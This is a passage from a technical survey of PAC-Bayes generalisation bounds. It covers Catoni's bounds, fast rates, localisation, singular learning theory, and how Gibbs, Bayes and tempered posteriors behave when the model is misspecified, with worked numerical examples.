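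Alquier points out that λ matters more for a Gibbs posterior than for empirical risk minimisation. In a bound for the hypothesis with the lowest training error, λ is only a tool for the proof, so a poor value loosens the guarantee without changing the predictor. A Gibbs posterior depends on λ, so tuning λ to a loose bound can also make the predictions worse.

### Catoni's exponential form

Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful when errors are rare, and the linear form inherits this. For the 0-1 loss the moment has an exact formula. Each of the n examples multiplies exp(−λ r(h)) by exp(−λ/n) if h gets it wrong, which happens with probability R(h), and by 1 otherwise. The average over samples is therefore

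[ 1 − R(h)(1 − exp(−λ/n)) ]ⁿ

Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, kept this expression as it is, after using an approximation in earlier versions. The rest of the proof is the same as before, and the result is

R(ρ) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −(λ r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ] / [ 1 − exp(−λ/n) ]

The right-hand side increases with λ r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π), so the Gibbs posterior minimises this bound too. For the ten classifiers, the best λ is 535, which gives a bound of 8.2%. The guess of 287 and the seven-value grid each give 8.9%. Both 8.9% bounds are valid guarantees, and they are slightly better than the 9.1% from Seeger's bound with Maurer's constant. If the ten classifiers had made no mistakes, λ could go to infinity, and the bound would be 0.8% instead of Maurer's 1.2%.

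The exponential form also copes better with a large λ. The Bayesian factor of 19 per mistake, for 5% label noise, corresponds to λ = 1,000 × ln 19, or 2,944. At that λ, the linear form gives 42% for the ten classifiers and the exponential form gives 15%. (With log loss, the value λ = n has a special role, which the next section takes up.)

Catoni assumes that the examples are independent but not that they come from the same distribution. If their distributions differ, R(h) means the error rate averaged over the n distributions. The bound for a Gibbs posterior also applies unchanged to a single hypothesis drawn once from that posterior and then kept. As in the bound for one fixed vote, the log-ratio ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) replaces the KL divergence. For a Gibbs posterior this log-ratio is −λ r(h) − ln Z, so the training error cancels out and the bound has the same value whichever hypothesis is drawn.

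### One proof for all of them

By 2007 there were at least three families of bounds, each with its own proof. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2009), in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers*, showed that the proofs differ only in how they measure the gap between r and R. Take any convex function D(r, R). With probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ at once,

D( r(ρ), R(ρ) ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(m/δ) ) / n

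where m is the average of exp(n·D(r(h), R(h))) over samples and over hypotheses drawn from π. The proof is the one for Seeger's bound with D in place of kl, and the only property of D that it uses is convexity.

The remaining steps are to choose D and limit m. The table includes the linear form because it fits the same pattern. The last column is for the ten classifiers and uses the best λ in hindsight for the two bounds with a λ.

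| D(r, R) | Limit on m | Bound | Ten classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(R − r)² | 2√n | McAllester, with a better constant | 12.8% |
| (λ/n)(R − r) | exp(λ²/8n) | Catoni, linear form | 11.3% |
| kl(r‖R) | 2√n | Seeger, with Maurer's constant | 9.1% |
| −ln(1 − R(1 − exp(−λ/n))) − (λ/n)r | 1 | Catoni, exponential form | 8.2% |

The last two rows are closely related. Germain and colleagues prove that the largest value of Catoni's D over all λ is exactly kl(r‖R). Seeger's bound is therefore what Catoni's would be at the best λ, plus the term ln(2√n)/n, which is added because λ need not be fixed in advance. A good guess at λ or a small grid of values can loosen the bound less than this term does, as it did for the ten classifiers.

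Catoni's D is linear in r, which makes the bound easy to minimise. When π and ρ are normal distributions over the weights of a linear classifier, centred at zero and w respectively, minimising the bound means minimising half the squared length of w plus λ times the training error of the Gibbs predictor. A support vector machine minimises nearly the same expression, with a different penalty for examples on the wrong side of the boundary or close to it. Germain and colleagues restricted ρ to normal distributions because sampling from the exact Gibbs posterior requires Monte Carlo methods whose accuracy they couldn't control. Catoni was less worried about this, citing Bayesian statisticians' experience with such computations.

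They tested three learning algorithms. The first minimised Seeger's bound with an uninformed prior. The second used half the data to build a prior and minimised the bound on the other half. The third minimised Catoni's objective but chose λ by cross-validation instead of using the value the bound recommended. The second and third were competitive with AdaBoost and support vector machines, and generally much better than the first. So Catoni's objective worked well, but the bound with an uninformed prior was a poor guide to how much weight to give the data.

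### How tight can these bounds be?

These bounds share a proof and differ in the choice of D. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for a fixed sample and posterior, no convex D gives a smaller bound than Catoni's exponential form at its best λ. For the ten classifiers, this proof therefore cannot give a bound below 8.2%, and the legitimate 8.9% is less than one percentage point above that.

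The floor is not a proven bound, because it uses a λ chosen after seeing the sample. Langford asked in 2002 whether Seeger's bound holds without its logarithm of n, which would make the floor a valid bound, and the question was still open when Foong and colleagues wrote. They show that no D fixed in advance can beat the floor on average over samples. They also trained a neural network to represent D and found cases in which it came close to the floor. In one of these, with samples of 30 examples and a divergence that was either 1 or 50, the learned D gave a tighter bound on average than Seeger's, which was tighter than Catoni's with any single λ. A fixed λ does poorly when the divergence varies a lot from sample to sample.

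The natural alternative to a PAC-Bayes bound is a test-set bound, where a learner holds back some examples, trains on the rest, and computes a guarantee from the number of mistakes on the held-back examples. If ρ = π, nothing has been learned from the sample and a PAC-Bayes bound is effectively a test-set bound. Even the floor then only equals the Chernoff version of the test-set bound, which is looser than an exact binomial calculation, and no choice of D can close this gap. With one mistake on 18 held-back examples and 90% confidence, the Chernoff version limits the risk to 24% and the exact one to 20%.

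Foong and colleagues then compared the two approaches on samples of only 30 examples, where holding data back hurts most. The tasks were artificial, with one-dimensional inputs and two classes. For each kind of bound, they trained a neural network on 80,000 such tasks to turn a sample into a classifier with the lowest possible guaranteed error, then evaluated it on 1,024 new tasks. Practical learners get far less help, but the aim was to see how tight the bounds could be in principle.

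Catoni's bound, the learned D and the unproven floor were nearly identical, and Seeger's bound was the loosest. When the PAC-Bayes learners used 12 of the 30 examples to choose a prior, Catoni's bound was slightly lower than any Chernoff test-set bound. The exact binomial test-set bound, with 12 examples for training and 18 for testing, was the lowest of all. But the classifiers it certified made roughly twice as many errors on new data as the PAC-Bayes ones, because they had learned from 12 examples instead of 30. With little data, it may therefore be necessary to choose between a more accurate classifier and a tighter bound.

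### From certificates to excess risk

These certificates don't show how close the Gibbs posterior's risk is to that of the best hypothesis in the class, h°. Showing that requires an oracle inequality. Excess risk here means the estimation error, R(ρ) − R(h°), not the Bayesian quantity of the same name.

Alquier derives the inequality from the linear bound. Replacing Markov's inequality with Jensen's gives a version that holds on average over samples, without the ln(1/δ) term. The Gibbs posterior minimises the right-hand side on every sample, and the average of a minimum is at most the minimum of the averages. For a ρ that doesn't depend on the sample, the average of r(ρ) is R(ρ). So

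average of R(ρ_λ) ≤ the smallest value, over all ρ, of R(ρ) + λ/8n + KL(ρ‖π)/λ

Now let ρ put all its weight on h°. With M hypotheses and a uniform prior, KL(ρ‖π) is ln M, and λ = √(8n ln M) gives an excess risk of at most

√( ln M / 2n )

For the 1,484 classifiers, this margin is 6.0 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 0.6 with 100,000. A version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ has roughly twice the margin, because it must bound both how far the Gibbs posterior's risk exceeds its training error and how far the training error of h° exceeds its risk.

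This is the slow rate, in which cutting the excess risk by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as much data. No faster rate is possible in the worst case. Suppose two classifiers disagree on every input and err on 49% and 51% of them. With 1,000 examples, the better one makes 20 fewer mistakes on average, but the standard deviation of that difference is 32, so the worse one looks better about a quarter of the time.

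### Fast rates

The worst case depends on the two classifiers being nearly equal in risk while disagreeing everywhere. Usually, a classifier that is nearly as good as h° also agrees with it on most inputs, and then the comparison between them has little noise. The Bernstein condition makes this precise. For some constant V, and for every h in the class,

variance of (loss of h − loss of h°) ≤ V × (R(h) − R(h°))

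Suppose h° is the true classifier and noise flips 5% of the labels. If h disagrees with h° on a fraction p of inputs, then on those inputs h is wrong 95% of the time and h° is wrong 5% of the time, so the excess risk of h is 0.9p. The two losses differ by 1 on those inputs and are equal elsewhere, so the variance of their difference is at most p, and V = 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 is enough. With 40% noise, V is 5. For the pair with error rates of 49% and 51%, V is about 50.

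Under this condition λ can be proportional to n. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, quote a theorem of Alquier's that has the following form on average over samples, with a constant c that depends on V:

excess risk of ρ_λ ≤ 2 × the smallest value, over all ρ, of [ excess risk of ρ + c·KL(ρ‖π)/n ]

Replacing Hoeffding's inequality in the proof with Bernstein's, which takes the variance into account, allows λ = n/2V and c = 2V. With 5% noise, the bound on the excess risk for the 1,484 classifiers is then 3.2 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 0.03 with 100,000, compared with 6.0 and 0.6 at the slow rate. Weaker versions of the condition, such as the margin assumption of Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov, give rates in between.

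Seeger's bound also shrinks like 1/n, but only when the training error is zero. Under the Bernstein condition, bounds on the excess risk shrink at that rate even when 5% of labels are wrong and every classifier makes mistakes. Seeger's bound limits the risk itself, and a risk near 5% is hard to measure precisely from 1,000 examples. The excess risk is the difference between two classifiers' risks, and most of the noise cancels when both are measured on the same examples.

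The learner needs V to set λ, but V depends on the unknown distribution. If λ is too large for the true V, the guarantee fails, and if it is too small, the learner loses some of the speed. Much of Catoni's monograph is about removing the need to know V. It replaces the margin assumption with quantities estimated from how the classifiers' errors vary together on the sample, and constructs estimators that reach the best possible power of n without requiring the learner to know which margin condition holds.

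### Localisation

For a class with d continuous parameters, ln M is replaced by a divergence that contains a ln n term. A learner with n examples can typically locate each parameter to within about 1/√n. The prior gives a region of that width in d directions a weight of order n^(−d/2), so a posterior concentrated on that region has a divergence from the prior of about (d/2) ln n. Most of this divergence comes from prior weight on hypotheses so bad that a few examples would rule them out.

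One of Catoni's theorems shows where the logarithm arises. Let π_β be the prior reweighted by exp(−βR(h)), where R is the true risk. This is the Gibbs distribution a learner would get if it knew R. The average risk of the Gibbs posterior ρ_λ is at most the risk of π_β averaged over all β between 0 and λ, multiplied by a factor that is close to 1 when λ is small compared with n. If the excess risk grows like the squared distance from the best parameters, and the prior is flat around them, the excess risk of π_β is about d/(2β), a result physicists call the equipartition of energy. This formula breaks down for small β, so the excess risk is capped at 1 there. Integrating the excess risk from β = 0 to λ then gives a logarithm. With d = 10 and λ = 450, the integral is 27.5.

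The part from β = 225 to 450 contributes only (d/2) ln 2, or 3.5. Localisation keeps only this part by using π_β as the prior, with β a fixed fraction of λ. The learner can't compute this prior because it depends on R, but the proof only requires a prior that doesn't depend on the sample, and this one doesn't. The divergence then contributes a term of order d instead of d ln n, and under the Bernstein condition the excess risk is of order d/n.

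This is enough for an oracle inequality, which doesn't have to be computed. For a certificate, Catoni shows that, with high probability, the divergence from the unknown prior π_β is at most the divergence from a Gibbs distribution built from the empirical risk, plus correction terms. The learner can in effect use a prior that depends on the data, but has to set a second parameter and accept worse constants. Catoni warns that the more sophisticated bounds are generally better only for samples that are large relative to the number of parameters, so the reader should try the simplest bounds first.

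The best possible prior for the bound that holds on average is the average of ρ over all samples that the learner might have seen. With this prior, the expected divergence equals the mutual information between the sample and the hypothesis drawn, which measures how much the hypothesis reveals about the data. Alquier remarks that other researchers missed Catoni's localisation technique and later rediscovered a simplified version as "mutual information bounds".

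### When parameters are redundant

The term (d/2) ln n depends on the excess risk rising in every direction away from the best parameters. In models with redundant parameters, it doesn't. Suppose a model predicts abx from an input x with mean square 1, where a and b are weights and the true answer is always 0. Under squared loss, the excess risk is a²b², which is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best parameters form two crossing lines instead of a point. If the model instead predicts ax₁ + bx₂ from two unrelated inputs, each with mean square 1, the excess risk is a² + b², which is zero only at a = b = 0.

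If the prior on both weights is uniform between 0 and 1, the quantity that plays the role of the divergence at λ = 1,000 is −ln of the prior average of exp(−1,000 × excess risk). It is 2.1 for the first model and 7.1 for the second, although both have two parameters.

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian models, measures this with a number called the real log canonical threshold. It describes how fast the prior weight of the near-optimal parameters shrinks as the definition of near-optimal gets stricter. The complexity term is the threshold times ln n, minus a smaller ln ln n correction in some cases. In an ordinary model the threshold is d/2. For the model that predicts abx it is 1/2 instead of 1, and in models with many more parameters than they need it can be far below d/2.

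Watanabe's results describe what happens as n grows while the model stays fixed, so they don't suit a model with more parameters than examples. Wang and Yang combine the threshold with PAC-Bayes arguments to bound the excess risk of Gibbs posteriors at finite n. They allow unbounded losses if very large values are rare enough. Unlike classical theory, they don't need to control the gap between risk and empirical risk over the whole parameter space. They apply the bounds to neural networks for regression and classification, and to filling in the missing entries of a matrix. The matrix model is a product of two smaller matrices, so it has the same kind of redundancy as ab. In these cases their bounds are substantially tighter than those based on the size of the model class.

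The threshold depends on the true risk function, and finding it takes tools from algebraic geometry that are hard to apply to complex models. The result is therefore an oracle bound. It shows how fast a Gibbs posterior approaches the best predictor in an oversized model, but it doesn't provide a computable risk bound for a trained predictor.

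## 2003 to 2026: when minimising a bound gives Bayes' rule

Catoni's bounds lead to the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the prior weight of each hypothesis h by exp(−λ r(h)), where r(h) is its average loss on the n observations. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight by the likelihood. The two factors are equal when the loss is the negative log-likelihood and λ = n, so the Bayes posterior minimises a PAC-Bayes bound. Tong Zhang and Peter Grünwald had noted the underlying algebra earlier. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, used it to derive risk guarantees for Bayesian methods without assuming that the model is true.

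### Log loss and λ = n

Suppose each hypothesis h gives a probability p(y|x, h) to every possible label. Its log loss on an example is −ln p(y|x, h), where y is the label that occurred. A probability of 0.8 costs 0.22 and a probability of 0.2 costs 1.61. The log losses on n examples add up to minus the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, and this product is the likelihood of h. Therefore

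exp(−n r(h)) = likelihood of h

With λ = n, the Gibbs posterior is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled to sum to 1, which is Bayes' rule. The rescaling constant Z is the model's evidence, also known as the marginal likelihood. Since the smallest value of r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ is −(ln Z)/λ, the Bayes posterior satisfies

r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/n = −(ln Z)/n

The section on averaging considered two hypotheses about a coin, one giving heads a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8, with equal prior weights. After 100 tosses with 54 heads, their average log losses are 0.972 and 0.861, and −(ln Z)/n, where Z is the evidence, is 0.868. This is only 0.007 above the better hypothesis's loss. The difference is (ln 2)/100, and it arises because the prior split its weight equally between two hypotheses.

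This gives MacKay's conjecture about evidence a form that covers noisy data. If the other terms of the bound are the same for every model, the model with the highest evidence has the lowest bound. With L models, the union bound adds (ln L)/n to each model's bound. Averaging over the models instead of selecting one replaces the largest Z with the sum of all the Zs, which can only lower the bound.

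Germain and colleagues illustrated the trade-off by fitting polynomials of degree 1 to 7 to 15 noisy points from a sine curve. The evidence was highest for degree 3. The divergence KL(ρ‖π) rose with every extra degree, while the training loss fell sharply from degree 2 to 3 and only slightly afterwards. On 1,000 new points, the loss tended to rise beyond degree 4. The evidence and the bound match exactly only if the bound uses the same constants for all the models. In Germain and colleagues' formula for linear regression, one of those constants grows with the number of parameters.

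### Losses without an upper limit

A hypothesis that gives the actual label a probability close to zero can have an arbitrarily large log loss, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. One remedy is to give such hypotheses no prior weight. The other is to go back to the general form of the bound, which holds for any loss:

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ ) / λ

Here Ψ is the logarithm of the average of exp(λ[R(h) − r(h)]) over samples and over hypotheses drawn from π. A bounded loss is only one way of limiting Ψ. Let V be the gap between a hypothesis's risk and its loss on one example. V is sub-Gaussian with variance factor s² if the average of exp(tV) is at most exp(t²s²/2) for every t, as it would be for a normal distribution. The sub-gamma condition allows heavier tails. It requires only that, for t between 0 and 1/c,

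average of exp(tV) ≤ exp( t²s² / (2(1 − ct)) )

At λ = n each example enters with t = 1, so c must be below 1. Germain and colleagues then obtain

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n + s²/(2(1 − c))

Their proof has a gap, however. It averages over the prior and then multiplies the results for the n examples as if they were independent. The losses are independent only given the hypothesis, like the tosses of the random coin in the introduction. The argument is sound if the same s² and c work for each hypothesis separately. In linear regression with a normal prior they don't, because the loss varies more the further the hypothesis is from the truth.

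The gap matters in their main numerical test, which has 20 inputs, a prior variance of 1/100 and an assumed noise variance of 2. For large ‖w‖, the prior density falls like exp(−50‖w‖²), while the exponential moment grows roughly like exp(n‖w‖²/4). With more than 200 examples, the growth outweighs the decay and Ψ is infinite, so the general bound gives no guarantee at λ = n. A smaller λ or a bounded set of weights avoids this.

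Grünwald, Pérez-Ortiz and Mhammedi (2023), in *Exponential Stochastic Inequality*, show that the standard conditions for fast rates require exponential control of only one tail. In a comparison of h with the best hypothesis, the probability that h looks much better on the sample than it is must be exponentially small. For the other tail, where h looks much worse than it is, mild limits on the first and second moments are enough.

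### The term that does not shrink

For a loss between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives Ψ/λ ≤ λ(b − a)²/(8n). At λ = n the right-hand side is (b − a)²/8 for any number of examples. In the coin example the loss is either 0.22 or 1.61, so this term is 0.24. After 54 heads in 100 tosses, the guarantee for the Bayes posterior is 0.868 + 0.030 + 0.240 = 1.14, while its true average log loss is 0.916. Even with unlimited data, the guarantee would be 0.24 too high.

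Setting λ = √n makes every added term shrink like 1/√n, so the bound becomes tight as n grows. For the coin, it gives a guarantee of 1.23 after 100 tosses, which is worse than the previous bound's, but it becomes better within a few hundred tosses. Its minimiser is a tempered posterior, with the likelihood raised to the power 1/√n. The Bayes posterior minimises the previous bound, which never becomes tight.

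This doesn't prove that Bayes' rule predicts badly, because the constant term doesn't depend on ρ and may come only from a crude proof. Under the Bernstein condition, for example, the excess risk can go to zero even when λ is proportional to n.

In the regression test with 20 inputs and the loss clipped to lie between 1 and 4, the bound at λ = n fell only from 6.4 with ten examples to 5.8 with a million. The fixed term makes up 4.5 of each value because Germain and colleagues used a looser constant than 1/8. With 1/8, the term would have been 1.1. The bound at λ = √n gave good guarantees only with about 100,000 examples or more. The sub-gamma formula gave the lowest values, with a fixed term of only 0.14, but its proof has the gap described above for most of these sample sizes.

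### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Now suppose the coin is fair, so both hypotheses are wrong. After 54 heads and 46 tails, the posterior odds are 4⁵⁴/4⁴⁶ = 4⁸, or 65,536 to 1 in favour of 0.8. The Bayesian forecast is 0.8 to four decimal places. Under squared loss, its excess risk over the ideal forecast of 0.5 is 0.3² = 0.09.

If there had been 54 tails, the forecast would have been 0.2. Only an exact tie, which has a probability of 8%, leaves the forecast at 0.5. More data don't help, because the gap between the numbers of heads and tails typically grows like √n, so the odds become more extreme, in a direction that depends on chance.

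Both hypotheses have an expected log loss of 0.916 on a fair coin, so R(ρ) is 0.916 for every ρ. The equal mixture forecasts 0.5 and has a log loss of 0.693. A bound on R(ρ) gives no credit for this improvement. Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, traces the problem to Jensen's inequality:

log loss of the mixture ≤ ρ-average of the hypotheses' log losses

The right-hand side is smallest when ρ puts all its weight on the best single hypothesis. The Bayes posterior minimises a bound on the right-hand side and, under standard conditions, converges to that hypothesis as the amount of data grows.

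Concentrating on one hypothesis is the best outcome if that hypothesis is true. More generally, it is best exactly when no mixture predicts better than the best single hypothesis, which can hold even when the model is wrong. For example, if the hypotheses give a coin a 0.2 or 0.8 probability of heads and it actually lands heads 90% of the time, every mixture forecasts between 0.2 and 0.8. The best available forecast is therefore 0.8, and the Bayes posterior concentrates on it. Averaging helps when the truth lies between the hypotheses.

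### Bounds on the mixture's log loss

Masegosa tightens Jensen's inequality by keeping the second term of a Taylor expansion. For each example, let v be the variance under ρ of the probabilities that the hypotheses give to the observed label, and let m be the largest of those probabilities. The logarithm curves by at least 1/m² over the relevant range, so

log loss of the mixture ≤ R(ρ) − average of v/(2m²)

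For the coin with equal weights, v is 0.09 and m is 0.8, so the limit falls from 0.916 to 0.846. A sharper version of the inequality gives 0.786, still above the true 0.693. The variance term lowers the limit more when the hypotheses disagree more, as the tandem loss does for majority votes. The PAC-Bayes theorem also treats pairs of hypotheses as the objects drawn from ρ. Masegosa could prove the theorem only for the weaker inequality, but used both to train models.

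Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2020), in *PAC^m-Bayes*, approximate the mixture by sampling instead. They draw m hypotheses from ρ, average the probabilities they give the label, and take the log loss of that average. Drawing one hypothesis gives R(ρ), and drawing more brings the value closer to the mixture's loss. For the coin with equal weights, the loss is 0.916 with one draw, 0.805 with two and 0.712 with ten.

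Their theorem bounds the mixture's risk by the empirical version of this quantity, plus KL(ρ‖π)/n at the Bayesian setting and terms that don't depend on ρ. Implementing it in software for approximate Bayesian inference requires changing one line to swap the order of averaging and taking the logarithm. More draws aren't always better, because one of the remaining terms can grow with m.

With infinitely many draws, the quantity to minimise is

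−(1/n) × the sum of ln(mixture's probability for yᵢ) + KL(ρ‖π)/n

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, study this minimiser and its counterparts for other ways of scoring forecasts. If the model is right, the minimiser settles on the true hypothesis, as the Bayes posterior does. If a mixture predicts better than any single hypothesis, the minimiser approaches the best mixture and stays spread out however much data arrives.

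The table shows four rules applied to the coin after 54 heads in 100 tosses. The excess is a rule's expected squared loss minus that of the ideal forecast, 0.5.

| Rule | Weight on 0.8 | Forecast | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes posterior (λ = 100) | 99.998% | 0.80 | 0.090 |
| Tempered posterior (λ = √n = 10) | 75% | 0.65 | 0.023 |
| Masegosa's second-order bound | 68% | 0.61 | 0.012 |
| Mixture's own log loss, plus KL(ρ‖π)/n | 56% | 0.54 | 0.0015 |

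Experiments on richer models gave the same ordering. Morningstar and colleagues trained small neural networks on 10,000 points from three regression problems. The assumed noise was wrong in a different way in each problem. All the methods used the same network and optimiser. The table shows the KL divergence between the true distribution and the learned forecast, which is zero for a perfect forecast.

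| Problem | Approximate Bayes | Second-order (sharper form) | Multi-sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise larger than assumed | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Noise varies with the input | 20.3 | 1.2 | 0.03 |
| Data with two branches | 14.2 | 11.6 | 0.15 |

In a smaller example, they fitted a single bell curve of fixed width to five points from a distribution with two peaks. The divergence was 9.6 bits for the Bayes posterior and 0.38 bits for the multi-sample rule in the limit of many draws. With infinite data, the divergence for the Bayes posterior would have been slightly worse, at 10.0 bits, because the posterior would have lost the little spread it had.

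These problems were built to make averaging valuable, and the gains on real images were smaller. Masegosa trained small networks to classify the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST. On the 10,000 test images, the log loss per image was 0.424 for a single network, 0.360 for approximate Bayes, 0.356 for the sharper second-order method and 0.348 for an ensemble of three networks trained with that method. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, the corresponding ensemble reduced the loss from 1.83 for a single network to 1.76, but none of the variational methods improved on the single network.

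The new rules should also not worsen predictions when the model is correctly specified. In Masegosa's toy linear regression with the correct noise level, all the methods scored within 0.02 of one another. But for a correctly specified neural network, the ensembles had a log loss of about 2.5, compared with 1.42 for approximate Bayes. Masegosa nevertheless describes the results as a close match.

### Giving the data less weight

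An older response keeps the average log loss but lowers λ. With η = λ/n, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to the power η, and η = 1 gives Bayes' rule. Statisticians call this a generalised, fractional or power posterior, and η the learning rate. *Learning Bounds for a Generalized Family of Bayesian Posterior Distributions* (Zhang, 2003) gives a reason to lower η even when the model is correct. How fast the generalised posterior concentrates on the truth depends only on the prior near the truth, whereas badly placed prior weight far from the truth can stop the ordinary Bayes posterior from concentrating.

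For misspecified models, the central condition determines which learning rates are safe. Let h° be the best hypothesis in the class. The condition is that, for every h,

average of ( p(y|x, h) / p(y|x, h°) )^η ≤ 1

If h° is the true distribution, the average at η = 1 is the total probability that h gives to the possible labels. This can't exceed 1, so Bayes' rule just satisfies the condition. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, 0.8 is the better hypothesis, and the average for the other hypothesis is 0.6 × 4^(−η) + 0.4 × 4^η, which is at most 1 only for η up to 0.29. If the coin is fair, no positive η satisfies the condition, because the two hypotheses are equally good but disagree.

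Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show how badly η = 1 can do in ordinary regression. They tossed a coin for each data point. Heads gave a random x between −1 and 1 and a y of pure noise around zero, while tails gave exactly (0, 0). The best polynomial, the constant zero, was in the model, whose only false assumption was that the noise is the same everywhere.

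With 100 points and polynomials up to degree 50, the Bayes posterior overfitted, even though the points at (0, 0) lie on the right curve. As the sample grew, the posterior moved towards more complex models. A learning rate of about 0.4 gave good predictions, as did Bayes' rule without the points at (0, 0).

Grünwald and van Ommen call the cause hypercompression, in which the mixture has a much lower log loss than any single hypothesis. The spread of the mixture's forecasts can vary with x, which is not possible for any single member of the model. This raises the likelihood, even though the complex polynomials in the mixture predict y poorly under squared error.

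Their SafeBayes algorithm chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it goes through the examples in order, computes the generalised posterior from the earlier examples, and adds up the hypotheses' log loss on the next example, averaged over that posterior. It then picks the η with the lowest total. Adding up the log loss of the mixture instead, which is the more Bayesian procedure, tends to select η close to 1, because hypercompression lowers the mixture's log loss.

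SafeBayes therefore aims to concentrate the posterior on the best hypothesis in the model, while the bounds on mixtures aim to avoid that concentration, which Masegosa blames for poor forecasts. The choice between them depends on the purpose. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that standard Bayes is fine for someone who cares only about log loss, but recommend SafeBayes for squared error and for a reliable estimate of that error.

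### Objections and later evidence

An orthodox Bayesian can object that a power posterior doesn't give coherent probabilities. In the coin example, the equal mixture before any tosses gives two heads in a row a probability of (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34. Forecasting one toss at a time with η = 0.1 gives 0.50 for the first head and 0.52 for the second, or 0.26 for both. Bayes' rule gives 0.68 for the second head, so the probability of both is 0.34 again. The predictively oriented posterior has a related defect, since there is no simple rule for updating it with one more observation.

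The more practical objection is that someone who knows the model is wrong should enlarge it. With a uniform prior over all possible biases of the coin, the forecast after 54 heads in 100 tosses is 55/102, or 0.54, and ordinary Bayes does as well as the best rule in the table. Morningstar and colleagues agree that fitting a mixture model works, but point out that such models are generally hard to fit. The modeller must also know how to enlarge the model.

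The evidence on tempering is mixed. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) reports that generalised Bayes outperforms standard Bayes in misspecified lasso and logistic regression. But *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the posterior concentrates on one best parameter, the forecasts become almost the same for every η in any fixed range, even if the model is wrong. In simulations with a normal model, forecasts barely changed as η went from 0.01 to 100 once the sample was moderately large. Tempering can help in small samples, but it doesn't correct the miscalibration of a wrong model.

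This theorem does not apply to the fair coin because two hypotheses are equally good there, so the benefit of tempering in that example is a special case. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time and 1,000 tosses give 600 heads, the Bayes posterior and the posterior with λ = √n both give a forecast of 0.80, with an excess of 0.04. Minimising the mixture's own log loss gives a forecast close to 0.60.

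For neural networks, the best λ is often above n, which gives the data more weight than Bayes' rule does. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect, and its cause is unsettled. The thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect implies both a misspecified model and underfitting. Other explanations include training on altered copies of images, unsuitable priors and poor approximations to the posterior. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to separate the effect of the prior from that of the approximation. If the prior is the main cause, changing it should change the cold posterior effect under every approximation method.

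Choosing the learning rate remains an open problem in simpler models too. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) gives conditions under which the posterior mean is still asymptotically normal when the learner picks η from the data in any way. Bounds on the mixture avoid that choice at λ = n, but their minimisers have no explicit formula. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) approximates these minimisers with a distribution whose density can be computed at any point, so standard sampling methods apply.

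## 1994 to 2026: excess risk when the data come from a Bayesian model

PAC-Bayes bounds hold whether or not the prior is true. A Bayesian who trusts the prior, and so assumes that the source of the data was drawn from it, can also ask how well the best possible learner will do on average. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) answered this for noise-free classification in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*.

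### A target drawn from the learner's prior

In the model of Haussler and colleagues, the target classifier is a random draw from the prior π. The learner sees inputs one at a time, predicts each label, and then sees the target's label. After some examples, the Bayes posterior is the prior restricted to the version space and rescaled. The learner can predict by majority vote, which they call the Bayes algorithm, or use the Gibbs predictor.

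Suppose classifiers with a share p of the posterior weight label the next input "spam". Because the target came from the prior, the probability that the true label is "spam" is also p. The vote errs with probability min(p, 1 − p), and the Gibbs predictor errs with probability 2p(1 − p), since it and the target must fall on opposite sides. The label itself carries H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information. For every p,

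min(p, 1 − p) ≤ 2p(1 − p) ≤ H(p)/2

If the learner gives one label probability p = 0.9, the vote errs with probability 0.10, the Gibbs predictor errs with probability 0.18, and half the information that the learner expects from the label is 0.23 bits. In general, either predictor's chance of a mistake is at most half the expected information. The vote's average risk is also never higher than the Gibbs predictor's, whereas for an arbitrary distribution over hypotheses it can be twice as high.

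Information adds up from one example to the next, so the expected number of mistakes over any number of examples is at most half the total information in the labels. That total is at most the information needed to identify the target classifier. For the 1,484 classifiers with a uniform prior, this is log₂ 1,484 = 10.5 bits, so either learner makes at most 5.3 mistakes on average, however long the sequence. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the expected information per label never rises, so the chance of a mistake on the thousandth example is at most 0.53%.

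Haussler and colleagues also considered learners with the wrong prior. Each label multiplies the prior weight of the version space by some factor v, and the Gibbs predictor gets that label wrong with probability 1 − v, which is at most −ln v. Summing over the examples gives at most ln(1/π(h)) expected mistakes when the target is h, because the version space always contains h. For the 1,484 classifiers this bound is 7.3 mistakes, whichever one is the target. The average over the prior is only slightly better here, but it can be much better when the prior is correct and far from uniform.

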